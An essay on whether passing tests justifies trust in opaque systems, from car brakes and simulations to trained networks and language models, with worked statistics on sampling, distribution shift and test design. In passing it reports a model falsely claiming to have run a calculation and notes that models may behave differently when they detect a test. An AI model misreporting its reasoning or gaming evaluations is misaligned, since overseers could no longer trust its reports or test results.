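# Trust in tested systems whose inner workings are not understood

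## What does it mean to trust a system without understanding it?

People depend every day on machines, substances and computer programs whose inner workings they cannot explain. These are called opaque systems, or black boxes, because a person can observe the inputs and outputs but does not understand how the inputs produce the outputs. The usual reason for depending on such a system is that somebody has tested it and it has worked so far. Philosophers of science asked how good that reason is for computer simulations, whose calculations are too long for anyone to check by hand. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, whose makers often cannot explain them either.

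A driver can trust her brakes without understanding them. She presses the pedal at a red light and the car slows, though she may not know that fluid in a pipe carries the pressure of her foot to the wheels. Nobody thinks she is careless, because engineers know how the brakes work, the manufacturer tested them, and they have worked every time so far.

### Who does not understand?

A mechanic could explain to a driver in an afternoon how the car works. But some medicines have passed clinical trials even though no expert fully knows how they act on the body. Understanding is missing for a different reason with trained neural networks, the kind of program behind most of today's AI, because nobody designed their mechanisms.

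A sorting office may use a program to read the postcodes on envelopes. A programmer could try to write rules for it (a 7 has a bar at the top and a slanting stem), but real handwriting has too many exceptions. So engineers set up a very large formula instead. It takes in the brightness of each point in a picture of a digit and produces ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The formula contains thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random, so its first answers are nonsense. To train it, the engineers run it on pictures whose right answers they know. After each batch, a routine works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have brought the scores closer to the right answers, and adjusts the weight in that direction. After many repetitions the formula reads digits well, although no person chose its weights.

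Companies build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, by training them on very large amounts of text. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the strategies a model learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The article introduces the company's work in interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Developers therefore have some understanding of how their models work, and they may gain more.

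Secrecy can put outsiders in the same position. *How the machine thinks*, an article on spam filters, credit scoring and similar programs, describes three forms of opacity: deliberate concealment by companies and states, a lack of technical training, and the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. When a scoring program turns down a customer for a loan, she usually cannot tell which of these keeps her from understanding the decision.

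It matters to whom a system is opaque. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines opacity relative to a person, and much of the later literature starts from this definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know every element of it that bears on whether its result deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque to her if, given the kind of being she is, she could not know them all. A car's brakes are opaque to the driver but not to the engineer, and a course in mechanics would change that for the driver. Humphreys had simulations in mind, which run through too many steps too fast for any person or group to follow in practice.

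Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, divide this definition into two cases. A person may fail to know the steps because she has no access to them, or because she cannot survey them, meaning check them with the time and mental capacity she has. The difference matters for the postcode reader because its engineers have full access to the steps and can print out every weight and every multiplication, but they still cannot find in the printout a reason for taking a particular scrawl to be a 7.

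Julian Newman, whose view Durán and Formanek discuss, does not think we have to accept opacity. He blames it on bad engineering and holds that well-built software consists of modules that people can inspect and correct. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering itself deliberately hides details from programmers. In any case, Newman's remedy seems less applicable to a trained network, since training does not produce labelled modules.

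### Reliance, trust and warranted trust

"Trust" is harder to define than "opaque". Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, an introduction for people who test military equipment, report more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology alone. Philosophers mostly start from reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* credits Richard Holton with the view that relying on something means planning on the supposition that it will happen, which you can do even if you have doubts. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance. For Annette Baier, it is the possibility of betrayal, as when a friend breaks a promise, whereas an alarm clock that fails to ring can only disappoint you.

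By that standard, nobody trusts a car. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, thinks the standard is too narrow. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and they feel more than disappointment when it fails. For Nguyen, trusting a thing means relying on it and no longer asking whether it will work. The driver at the red light trusts her brakes this way. She stops trusting them if a warning light comes on, even though she may still have to rely on them to get home.

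Nguyen's sense of trust suits tested machines well enough, provided one also says what the system is trusted to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) do this with the idea of a contract, which is any explicit expectation about what a system will do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the system if she believes it is trustworthy in this sense and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Trust therefore requires that she run some risk. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, shows why the choice of contract matters with the example of a military targeting system that might dependably find and hit enemy vehicles but never take account of civilians nearby. A long series of successful hits would support trust in the system's aim, but not in its treatment of bystanders.

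Jacovi, Miller and their colleagues call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, they propose imagining that the system becomes worse at its task. If the person's trust would not drop, it is unwarranted. Trust based on a diagnostic program's professional-looking screens is therefore unwarranted, even if the program's predictions are excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

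The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" more broadly, to cover trust that is justified, because it rests on good evidence, or well-grounded, because its object is trustworthy. Trust can meet one condition without the other. A buyer who reads a careful and honest test report on a machine with an undetected flaw is justified in trusting the machine, even though it is untrustworthy. Evidence from tests can make such cases uncommon but cannot rule them out.

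Much of the empirical research concerns how people come to trust a system. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) reviews studies in which people abandoned algorithms after seeing them err, and others in which people relied on algorithmic advice more than on human judgement. The common theme is that how much people rely on a system should match how capable it is. The review finds much less in this literature on how to decide whether a particular recommendation deserves to be relied on.

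### Reasoning and behaviour as evidence

Jacovi and Miller's group identify two sources of warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from the system's reasoning. The user must understand the reasoning the system actually follows, and it must match her idea of good reasoning for the task, as when a doctor cites respectable studies for a diagnosis. A simple program can give an expert grounds for intrinsic trust but give a layman none, because he doesn't know what the reasoning should be.

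Language models readily describe their own reasoning, but the descriptions may be false. Fortune (2025) quotes Josh Batson, an Anthropic researcher, on a case in which a model claimed to have run a calculation, but his team's interpretability tools showed no evidence that it had.

*Extrinsic* trust comes from observed behaviour. Patients can trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses in this way, without following her thinking. A behavioural test provides the same kind of evidence, because it judges a system only by what it does on chosen inputs. Jacovi and Miller's group conclude that extrinsic trust amounts to trust in the evaluation. The test must be one that only a system capable of keeping the contract could pass, so its cases must resemble those the system will face later.

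Suppose the postcode reader in the sorting office gets 1 in 1,000 printed postcodes wrong and 1 in 20 handwritten ones. In March the engineers test it on 10,000 envelopes, of which 9,000 are printed and 1,000 handwritten. They can expect about 59 errors, 9 on the printed envelopes and 50 on the handwritten ones, and they report that the machine is right more than 99 per cent of the time. In December the Christmas cards arrive, and half the envelopes are handwritten. Out of 10,000, the machine now misreads about 5 printed postcodes and 250 handwritten ones. Errors have more than quadrupled, although the machine has not changed and the March report was accurate.

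The *distribution* changed between March and December. A distribution is the range of situations that a system meets, together with how often each occurs. The March envelopes came from the test distribution, and the December ones came from the deployment distribution, which is what the system meets in real use. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. To get a figure for December, the engineers would have needed a representative sample, with each kind of envelope appearing about as often as it does in December. Here only the proportions changed, but a shift can also introduce something that was missing from the test, such as white ink on red envelopes. The March figures contain no information about how well the machine will read those.

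Even with a representative sample, the test is reliable only if the engineers know the right answers and the score measures what the post office wants. A simple count of errors gives the same weight to a letter sent to the next street as to one sent to the far end of the country.

Something similar happened with Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Before the 2003 war in Iraq, according to Razin and Alexander, its tests involved a few trial interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that had not come up in the tests, and Patriot shot down two of the planes, killing three people. The operators' training also contributed to the deaths. They had time to see that the tracks were not missiles, but they had been taught to trust the system rather than question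 it.

### The argument from testing

The case for trusting AI on the strength of tests can be put in three lines:

1. People reasonably trust some opaque systems because those systems have passed tests.
2. People can test AI systems too.
3. So people can reasonably trust AI systems that pass.

The conclusion follows only if passing a test is as good a sign of later behaviour in an AI system as it is in the opaque things people already trust. This premise usually goes unstated.

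Wood argues that people would count an opaque military system as capable if it worked as intended under a great many test conditions, and that they may take it to be more reliable the more conditions it survives without failing. He thinks trust does not require transparency, since people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. Fortune reports that some AI experts dismiss worries about black boxes for the same reason, and a post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) adds that many of our own brain processes are inaccessible even to us.

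The comparison with people may be weaker than it seems, because people can assume that other minds work roughly as their own do. That assumption may account for some of the trust that the comparison attributes to track record. In addition to testing, Wood wants the people who use such systems to think of themselves as handlers, like the handler of a trained dog, who learns from long familiarity when the animal is likely to misbehave.

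The word "because" in the first premise is open to dispute. Durán and Formanek argue that researchers may believe the results of an opaque computation if the process is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation (roughly, checking that the program computes what it should and that its results fit the world), analysis of how far results hold up when assumptions vary, the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Expert knowledge involves some understanding. If partial understanding has always been part of the reason for trusting simulations, and perhaps medicines, then passing tests was never the whole reason. According to Humphreys, philosophers of science have long asked the related question of whether the user of an instrument must know what happens between input and output to know that its display is accurate.

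Hardly anyone denies the second premise in its literal sense, since engineers test AI systems constantly, but some doubt that engineers can test them well enough. A disastrous failure may be too rare to appear in any practical number of trials, people may use a chatbot in ways that no tester anticipated, and a language model may behave differently when it detects a test.

In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) dispute the unspoken premise that a record of right and wrong answers settles how far a judgement deserves belief. They imagine an oncologist who gets 950 judgements in 1,000 right and an AI system that gets 990 right. The two disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. On their records alone, the AI system should be believed. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that trained networks can make different kinds of errors from people. In a well-known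 case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, but a network classified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. They also borrow from Humphreys an imaginary man called Roger, who almost always identifies pictures of cubes correctly but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Such an error makes one wonder whether Roger knew what a cube was even when he was right.

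The panda example is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone engineered the picture to produce the mistake, and it doesn't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use. A defender of the argument could also say that testers should weigh errors by the harm they do instead of counting them all alike. That would deal with strange errors found during testing, but not with those that first appear in use.

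## Why do people rely on things they do not understand?

The argument from testing starts from the claim that people reasonably trust some opaque systems because those systems have passed tests. This claim is about both why people rely on the systems and whether they are right to do so, but the cause of someone's reliance can differ from what justifies it. For example, a nervous passenger may board a plane only because everyone else in the queue is boarding, even though there are much better reasons to think the plane is safe.

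### What makes people rely

One cause is that people rarely notice how little they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil showed this in 2002. Participants first learned to rate their own understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including a zip and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

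People rated their understanding of how things work higher before trying to explain it than afterwards, an effect called the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (how to cook pasta), so general overconfidence can't be the whole explanation.

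The effect seems robust. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. It is less clear what the drop in ratings measures. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, report that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. So a person who lowers her rating for the zip may just have become more modest, without finding a particular gap in her knowledge of zips.

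*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a reason why people so often overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. They may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves travel. Once the music plays, she feels that she understands how the speaker works.

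People also rely on what others know. Keil (2003) argues in *Folkscience* that they supplement their sketchy ideas of how things work with an ability to judge who knows what, which lets them use the division of intellectual labour. Keil (2010) points out in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists may not be very different. But *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may believe they know whatever they could get from a search engine or an AI system, and that this illusion grows when they mistake a shallow explanation from such a source for a deep one.

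None of these experiments measured reliance itself, and participants presumably kept using zips after failing to explain how they work. The illusion probably explains only why relying on things we don't understand so seldom feels like a leap of faith.

Habit and track record explain more of this reliance. A driver whose brakes have worked ten thousand times has stopped questioning them, which is what Nguyen means by trust. The brakes' record is good evidence because she would have noticed a failure. A track record is weaker evidence when errors are hard to see. She will notice when a navigation app sends her down a dead end, but not when a program summarising a long contract leaves out the one clause that matters. Her confidence in the summaries can grow just as fast as her confidence in the brakes, on much weaker evidence.

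People also rely on things they do not understand because they trust institutions. Someone who buys a kettle may know nothing about its wiring and may never have owned one of that make. She assumes that a standard sets out what the maker must test, that a regulator can take dangerous kettles off the shelves, and that the maker will have to pay if one burns her. Where these assumptions are true, they justify her reliance as well as explain it, because the maker has a motive to find faults before she does. But people rely on institutions whether or not those institutions have done their job. Some patients treated with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, received overdoses. They could not see what had gone wrong from the treatment table. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) lists inadequate testing that missed critical bugs, cryptic error messages, operators without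 the training to respond to them, and the lack of an independent safety mechanism to catch a software failure.

### Following an AI system's advice

Researchers can study reliance on AI advice by comparing the answer a person gives alone, the system's answer and her final answer. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) call reliance appropriate if she starts out wrong and follows correct advice, or starts out right and ignores incorrect advice. She over-relies if she starts out right but follows incorrect advice.

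A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled more than 100 studies of people working with AI. People with AI help often did better than people alone, but on average they did not outperform the better of the person or the system working alone. The combination did worse than that in prediction tasks, but better in creative tasks such as making images or text. Showing people the system's explanations or its confidence did not reliably help.

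The result for prediction tasks could come from people following bad advice or from people ignoring good advice, and the scores alone can't show which. Suppose that a doctor and a program each read 100 scans. Both are right on 75, only the program is right on 15, only the doctor is right on 5, and both are wrong on the last 5. Alone, the doctor scores 80 and the program 90. A doctor who always knew which of them was right would score 95. Now suppose that she works with the program and scores 87. She could reach that score by accepting its correct advice 10 times out of 15 and giving up 3 of her own 5 correct readings, which is over-reliance. She could also reach 87 by keeping all 5 of her correct readings and accepting its correct advice only 7 times, in which case she relied on it too little.

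The pooled studies also cover older systems. As systems improve, people have fewer occasions to follow wrong advice, but they may get less practice at spotting it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that misconceptions about general-purpose AI can lead people to rely on it too much and to use it for tasks it cannot do, but this warning is not a measurement of how often that happens. The report lists references to non-existent precedents in legal briefs among the known failures of such systems. Anyone with access to a law library can catch this error by looking up the precedent, without understanding the model, so the model's opacity is not much of an excuse for missing it.

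### Hardwig's case for relying on others

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that relying on what one doesn't understand is often the rational thing to do. He believes, for instance, that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, but he has evidence for neither. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them.

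Hardwig answers that a layman can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe something. The layman's belief is then rational even if he has not done the research, could not do it, cannot judge its quality and would not understand it. Otherwise, Hardwig argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture came to know more. He thinks the ideal of always thinking for oneself is romantic, and that a person who lived by it would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than one who deferred to experts.

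According to Hardwig, a layman's reasons for believing an expert's claim are not evidence for the claim itself. Suppose a cardiologist has ten findings which indicate that an irregular heartbeat is harmless. When her patient learns that she has them, the patient learns something about the cardiologist, but this is not an eleventh finding that the heartbeat is harmless. So when people rely on one another in a chain, Hardwig says, the chain has to end with a person who has the evidence.

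On Hardwig's account, experts must have carried out sustained and systematic inquiry into the question, and it must be the sort of question that inquiry helps to settle. Their views don't have to be true. Experts must also be honest, and a layman can rationally refuse to defer to one who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more for laymen than for fellow experts, who can test the arguments themselves. They apply directly to AI, where the company that reports the test results is often the one selling the model. If the best experts disagree, the layman should suspend belief or admit that he has no rational basis for choosing.

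Experts also rely on one another. Hardwig describes an experiment in particle physics whose report had 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years making and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. They then measured about 300,000 events to find the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the article. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the knower is the team as a whole. He thinks many people will find the second conclusion easier to accept because it preserves the old idea that knowing something requires understanding it.

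### Where does the chain end?

A trained network complicates both options in that choice. If a program marks a shadow on a scan as a tumour, the patient relies on her doctor, the doctor on the hospital, and the hospital on an engineer who tested the program. The engineer knows that 97% of the shadows it marked in the test were tumours, but she knows nothing about this particular shadow. By Hardwig's standard, she is a layman like everyone else in the chain, because she too has only a reason to think well of the source.

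A defender can reply that Hardwig defines "evidence" too narrowly. If 97 of 100 marked shadows are tumours, then the mark makes it more likely that this shadow is a tumour, and so is evidence in the ordinary statistical sense. Hardwig grants that the point depends on delicate questions about what evidence is. I think the defender is right at least that a test result can end the chain with a person who has evidence.

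In Hardwig's physics team, each step of the work belonged to someone who knew how to do it, so the team understood the result even if no single member did. With a trained network, the engineers, doctors and physicists together could still be unable to explain why the program marked a particular shadow. Hardwig's collective knower would then lack part of the understanding too. Interpretability research may supply some of it, but until it does, anyone who defends reliance on such a program needs an account of justification that doesn't require understanding.

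### Trusting the process

Process reliabilism, a theory due mainly to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer does not have to know how the process works. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If today's good cup came from a reliable machine, and not by luck from a bad one, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good too.

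In its plain form the theory doesn't require the believer to have reasons for thinking the process reliable. Durán and Formanek find that too lenient for science, where researchers work hard to show that their methods work. Under their own version, computational reliabilism, a researcher may believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, but if she claims that a checking procedure makes it reliable, she has to give reasons for trusting that procedure. A simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated, for instance, may start from a random distribution of households. If the program that supplies the random numbers is faulty, the results are worthless, however carefully the rest was built. Reliability therefore also needs a chain of reasons, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where it ends, whereas Hardwig had an answer to the corresponding question.

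Durán later extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, including machine learning. He contrasts it with transparency, the view that a person is justified in believing an output if someone can show how the algorithm arrived at it. Durán thinks the justification comes from outside the algorithm, from what he calls reliability indicators. He insists that reliability is a tendency to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet, and not just a track record. A good record is evidence of that tendency, just as a run of good espressos is evidence that the machine is reliable.

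He sorts the indicators into three types. Indicators of *technical performance* include accuracy, low error rates, careful handling of data and tolerance of changed conditions. For example, researchers can compare a program's predictions about the course of a disease with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of it. A method's history is also an indicator, because programmers tend to keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have failed.

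Indicators of *scientific practice* concern how well the algorithm fits what researchers already know. Durán's main example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, including about 1,120 of people without convictions, and reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that about 95 per cent of the classifications were correct, but it is actually the chance that the network ranks a randomly chosen photograph from the criminal group above one from the other group. As a check, Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and trained the network again. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. So the network had found some real pattern in the photographs, though the check could not show what the pattern was.

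Durán holds that such an output, whatever the score, does not justify believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network used none of researchers' knowledge about them. He calls programs like this "just a bunch of data analysis".

I agree with the verdict, but the example proves less than he wants. He also doubts that the network would do as well on a larger and more varied set of faces. If it would not, it was never reliable in the technical sense, and a better test would have been enough to show that. To show that accuracy is not sufficient, he would need a network that stayed accurate on every relevant population and still did not deserve belief, which is much harder to imagine.

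The remaining type, the *social construction of reliability*, covers debate, replication and acceptance or rejection by the people affected. BenevolentAI, a system that searches medical literature and data, led researchers to propose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with poor immunity. The original researchers largely accepted this concern, and further laboratory tests supported their belief in the drug. For Durán, this debate helped make the system's output credible because it settled how much evidence was needed and which errors people could tolerate. Ferrario and colleagues also include routine practices in this type, such as staff training, incident reports, audits, records of software versions and clear responsibility for outcomes.

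Durán considers good technical performance, expert knowledge and scientific fit each necessary but not sufficient. He leaves open how to weigh these indicators when they conflict, which is a serious gap in practice. Two hospitals could agree on every fact about a program but disagree about whether to rely on it, one impressed by its accuracy and the other worried by its lack of any medical theory, and they could not use computational reliabilism to decide which was right.

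The indicators of scientific practice also fit some AI systems badly. BenevolentAI's developers built knowledge about genes, drugs and diseases into it, whereas the developers of a language model choose its training text and general design but do not write a theory of medicine into it. Durán allows for programs without built-in theory if the relevant experts assess their outputs afterwards. He imagines a version of BenevolentAI that only analyses data, and says researchers could believe its suggestion once they had fitted it into what they know about the disease and run some clinical trials. This works for a drug, because researchers can test the suggestion before patients rely on it. But when someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, no experts assess the answer before that person can act on it.

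### Reliable at what?

Reliabilism also has an older difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. Every use of a system belongs to many kinds of use, and the system may be reliable for some of them and not for others. Statisticians have a similar difficulty, the reference-class problem, because the probability they assign to an event depends on which group of events they count it in.

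Suppose a clerk using the postcode reader picks up one envelope and wonders whether to believe the machine's reading. If he treats it as an envelope like those in the March test, the chance of error is about 0.6 per cent. But it is handwritten, and for handwritten envelopes the chance is 5 per cent. It is also in green ink, written by a ninety-year-old, and perhaps nobody has tested that combination. If he keeps adding details, he ends up with a class that contains only this envelope, where the error rate is either 0 or 100 per cent and he doesn't know which. He can't judge whether the process is reliable until someone specifies which process is meant, such as reading all envelopes or reading only handwritten ones.

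Durán mentions a similar case in medicine, in which a network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in the care patients received, while physicians expected a program to compare patients as if they all received the same care. The output was fine as a forecast of what would happen to asthmatics under their usual treatment, but using it to decide who could safely go without that treatment could have been deadly. A tester who recorded only whether predictions were right or wrong would see no difference between these uses.

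Durán replies that algorithms may be only *locally* reliable. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States by his account, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to what local doctors judged best. Durán also notes reports that IBM exaggerated many of its claims, and agreement with local doctors is not the same as being right. Still, it would be odd to call the program reliable or unreliable without saying where.

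Ferrario and colleagues define a system as reliable only for a stated task in a given context. In their example, a forensic laboratory uses a tool for comparing recorded voices only under conditions in which it has been validated, such as a certain length of recording, a certain language and no strong disguise. They also ask for separate error rates for different groups of people, since a low average can hide high error rates for a few groups.

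This practice is sensible and makes an otherwise impossible question manageable, but somebody still has to decide which differences matter. The laboratory lists disguise and language because experts know something about what distorts a voice. With a trained network, people may not know which features of the input affect its errors. The panda that the network misclassified as a gibbon looked unchanged to people, so nobody would have thought to put pandas altered in this way in a separate class. Choosing the reference class therefore requires some of the understanding that reliabilism was meant to make unnecessary.

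A reliabilist can also count the user as part of the process. Ferrario and colleagues imagine Jack, a mathematics student who does his exercises with a free language model that often makes plausible mistakes. He asks it for alternative calculations, tries extreme cases and checks its steps against his textbook. Jack and the model together may be a somewhat reliable process even though the model alone is not. A classmate who copies Jack's answers then has some reason to believe them, though a weaker one than if experts had tested the model thoroughly on mathematics. But this reliability comes from Jack's checking, which he can do because he understands the mathematics. A user without that understanding would be part of a different process with a different error rate.

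Ferrario and colleagues report that the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, in recent criticism, stresses the importance of a system's internal properties and the difficulty of diagnosing failures from outside. They reply that computational reliabilism can count knowledge of the internals as one indicator among others, often an optional one, and that monitoring and clear procedures for reporting problems can make failures easier to anticipate, detect and correct. How well this answers him depends on the kind of failure. If a spam filter starts losing ordinary emails, people will complain, and the engineers can correct it before much harm is done. Monitoring helps less when the first failure does serious harm, or when nobody can tell from the output that anything has gone wrong.

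## How can a test justify trust without an explanation?

A person who understands a system can often work out what it will do in a new case. Without that understanding, she has to test it on some cases and draw a conclusion about the rest. If she picks the cases at random, she can calculate how far wrong that conclusion is likely to be without knowing how the system works.

### Why random picks are enough

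Suppose a million letters pass through the sorting office in a week, and the postcode reader would misread 50,000 of them. Nobody knows which ones, or why. The engineers pick 100 letters at random and check the machine's readings. Each pick has a 95 per cent chance of being a letter that the machine reads correctly, so the chance that all 100 are is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. So engineers who find no errors in such a sample have good reason to think that the machine misreads fewer than 1 letter in 20.

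The machine might fail on green ink, shaky handwriting or something that no person could put into words. The calculation is the same in each case, because its probabilities come from how the engineers pick the letters. The engineers therefore have to pick at random. If they took the top 100 letters from a tray, those might all be printed bills from one bank.

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how misleading a random sample is likely to be. Suppose the engineers check n letters, each picked independently. The chance that the share of errors in the sample differs from the true error rate by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If δ is the risk of a misleading sample that they are willing to run, solving for n gives a number of tests that is large enough:

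n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

To estimate the error rate to within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, they set ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.05. Then ln(2/δ) is about 3.69 and 2ε² is 0.0002, so they need to test about 18,400 letters. The formula doesn't include the total number of letters in the post or the number of weights in the network. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take four times as many test letters, about 73,800, while raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent would only about double the number, to 38,000.

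The 95 per cent describes the procedure. If engineers repeated the test many times with fresh samples, their estimate would be off by more than a percentage point at most 1 time in 20, but they can't tell from a single test whether its estimate is one of those.

Hoeffding's formula gives a wide margin because it has to hold for any true error rate, including rates near 50 per cent, where samples vary most. For the March test, with 59 errors in 10,000 letters, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. Methods that account for the low error rate give a margin of about 0.15 points.

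The formula also works for scores other than right and wrong, if they have a known maximum. It makes sense to weigh errors by the harm they do, so the post office could count 1 for a letter sent to the next street and 10 for one sent to the far end of the country. But the number of tests needed grows with the square of the maximum, so by this formula the engineers would need a hundred times as many letters to estimate the average score to the same precision.

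### When the test finds no failures

Sometimes a system passes every test. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1−p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, the tester looks for the p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

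After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would still pass all 3,000 tests about 74 per cent of the time, so her result hardly distinguishes it from a system that never fails. She would need three million tests without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

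One failure in 3,000 tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The engineers may find and repair the fault, but they can't then count the other 2,999 tests as a run without failures, because those tests were done on the old version and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

### Making the tests resemble real use

Testers can easily pick at random from a tray of letters, but for a program that nobody has used yet, they have to invent the inputs, and they tend to invent ones that interest them. In 1993 the software engineer John Musa described a remedy called the operational profile. His *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, on StickyMinds, defines an operation as a major task that returns control to the system when finished, and an operational profile as the complete set of operations with their probabilities.

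Suppose a railway company wants to test new software for its ticket machines. The engineers first list what passengers can do at a machine. They then count how often passengers did each thing on the old machines last month, and divide each count by the total of 20,000 uses. Finally, they allocate 1,000 tests in the same proportions.

| Operation | Uses last month | Probability | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
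| Buy a single ticket | 12,000 | 0.60 | 600 |
| Buy a return ticket | 5,000 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Collect a booked ticket | 2,800 | 0.14 | 140 |
| Get a refund | 200 | 0.01 | 10 |

Testers also have to choose the details of each test, such as the destination and the method of payment, in realistic proportions. If a detail makes a big difference to the software, they can split the operation into separate ones, each with its own probability. For Fone Follower, a telephone service, Musa (1999) splits voice calls to customers without a pager into answered calls, with a probability of 0.18, and unanswered calls, with 0.17. Fax calls remain a single operation, with a probability of 0.15.

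Ten tests are too few to reveal much about refunds, and a machine that keeps a passenger's money does more harm than one that is slow to print a ticket. *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* (Williams, 2014), a tutorial on Musa's method, therefore combines the profile with information about how critical each operation is. The railway engineers might run 500 tests of single tickets and find 1 failure, 200 of returns and find 1, 100 of collections and find none, and 200 of refunds and find 10. That is 12 failures in 1,000 tests, or 1.2 per cent, but passengers will see a far lower rate because they rarely ask for refunds. Multiplying each operation's failure rate by its probability and adding the results gives about 0.3 per cent. The engineers can thus test refunds heavily without overstating how often the machine as a whole fails.

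The figure is accurate only if the profile is. If passengers ask for refunds three times as often on the new machines, the overall failure rate rises to about 0.4 per cent, much as the postcode reader's rose at Christmas. This error is small and easy to correct, but it would be harder to correct for an operation that the engineers left off the list, because they would have no failure rate for it.

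### Held-out test sets

Engineers who train a network usually test it on data they have already collected. Before training, they shuffle the data, set aside perhaps a fifth as the held-out test set, and train the network on the rest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes test data as "never shown to the algorithm during training", in a passage that the law firm King & Spalding quotes.

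The engineers can't use the training pictures for this, because a large enough network can memorise the answers to them. It could then score 100 per cent on those pictures and do no better than guessing on new ones. The held-out pictures had no influence on the weights, so they serve the same purpose as the letters picked at random from the week's post, and Hoeffding's formula applies to them.

However, the engineers have picked at random only from the pictures they collected. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance for manufacturers, gives an example of how this can go wrong. If all the pictures of melanoma in a collection of skin photographs include a ruler, a network could learn to detect rulers. Held-out photographs from the same collection will have the same rulers, so the network will do well on them although it can't recognise a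 melanoma. The FDA therefore wants to know whether the test data are independent of the training data, for instance because they come from completely different clinics.

Shuffling can also split related data between the training and test sets. If a scan of a patient's left knee goes into the training set and one of her right knee into the test set, the test patient is not entirely new to the network. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of regulators from several countries, addresses such cases in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), a set of ten principles. The regulators want developers to consider every possible source of dependence between the two sets, including shared patients, sites and data collection methods.

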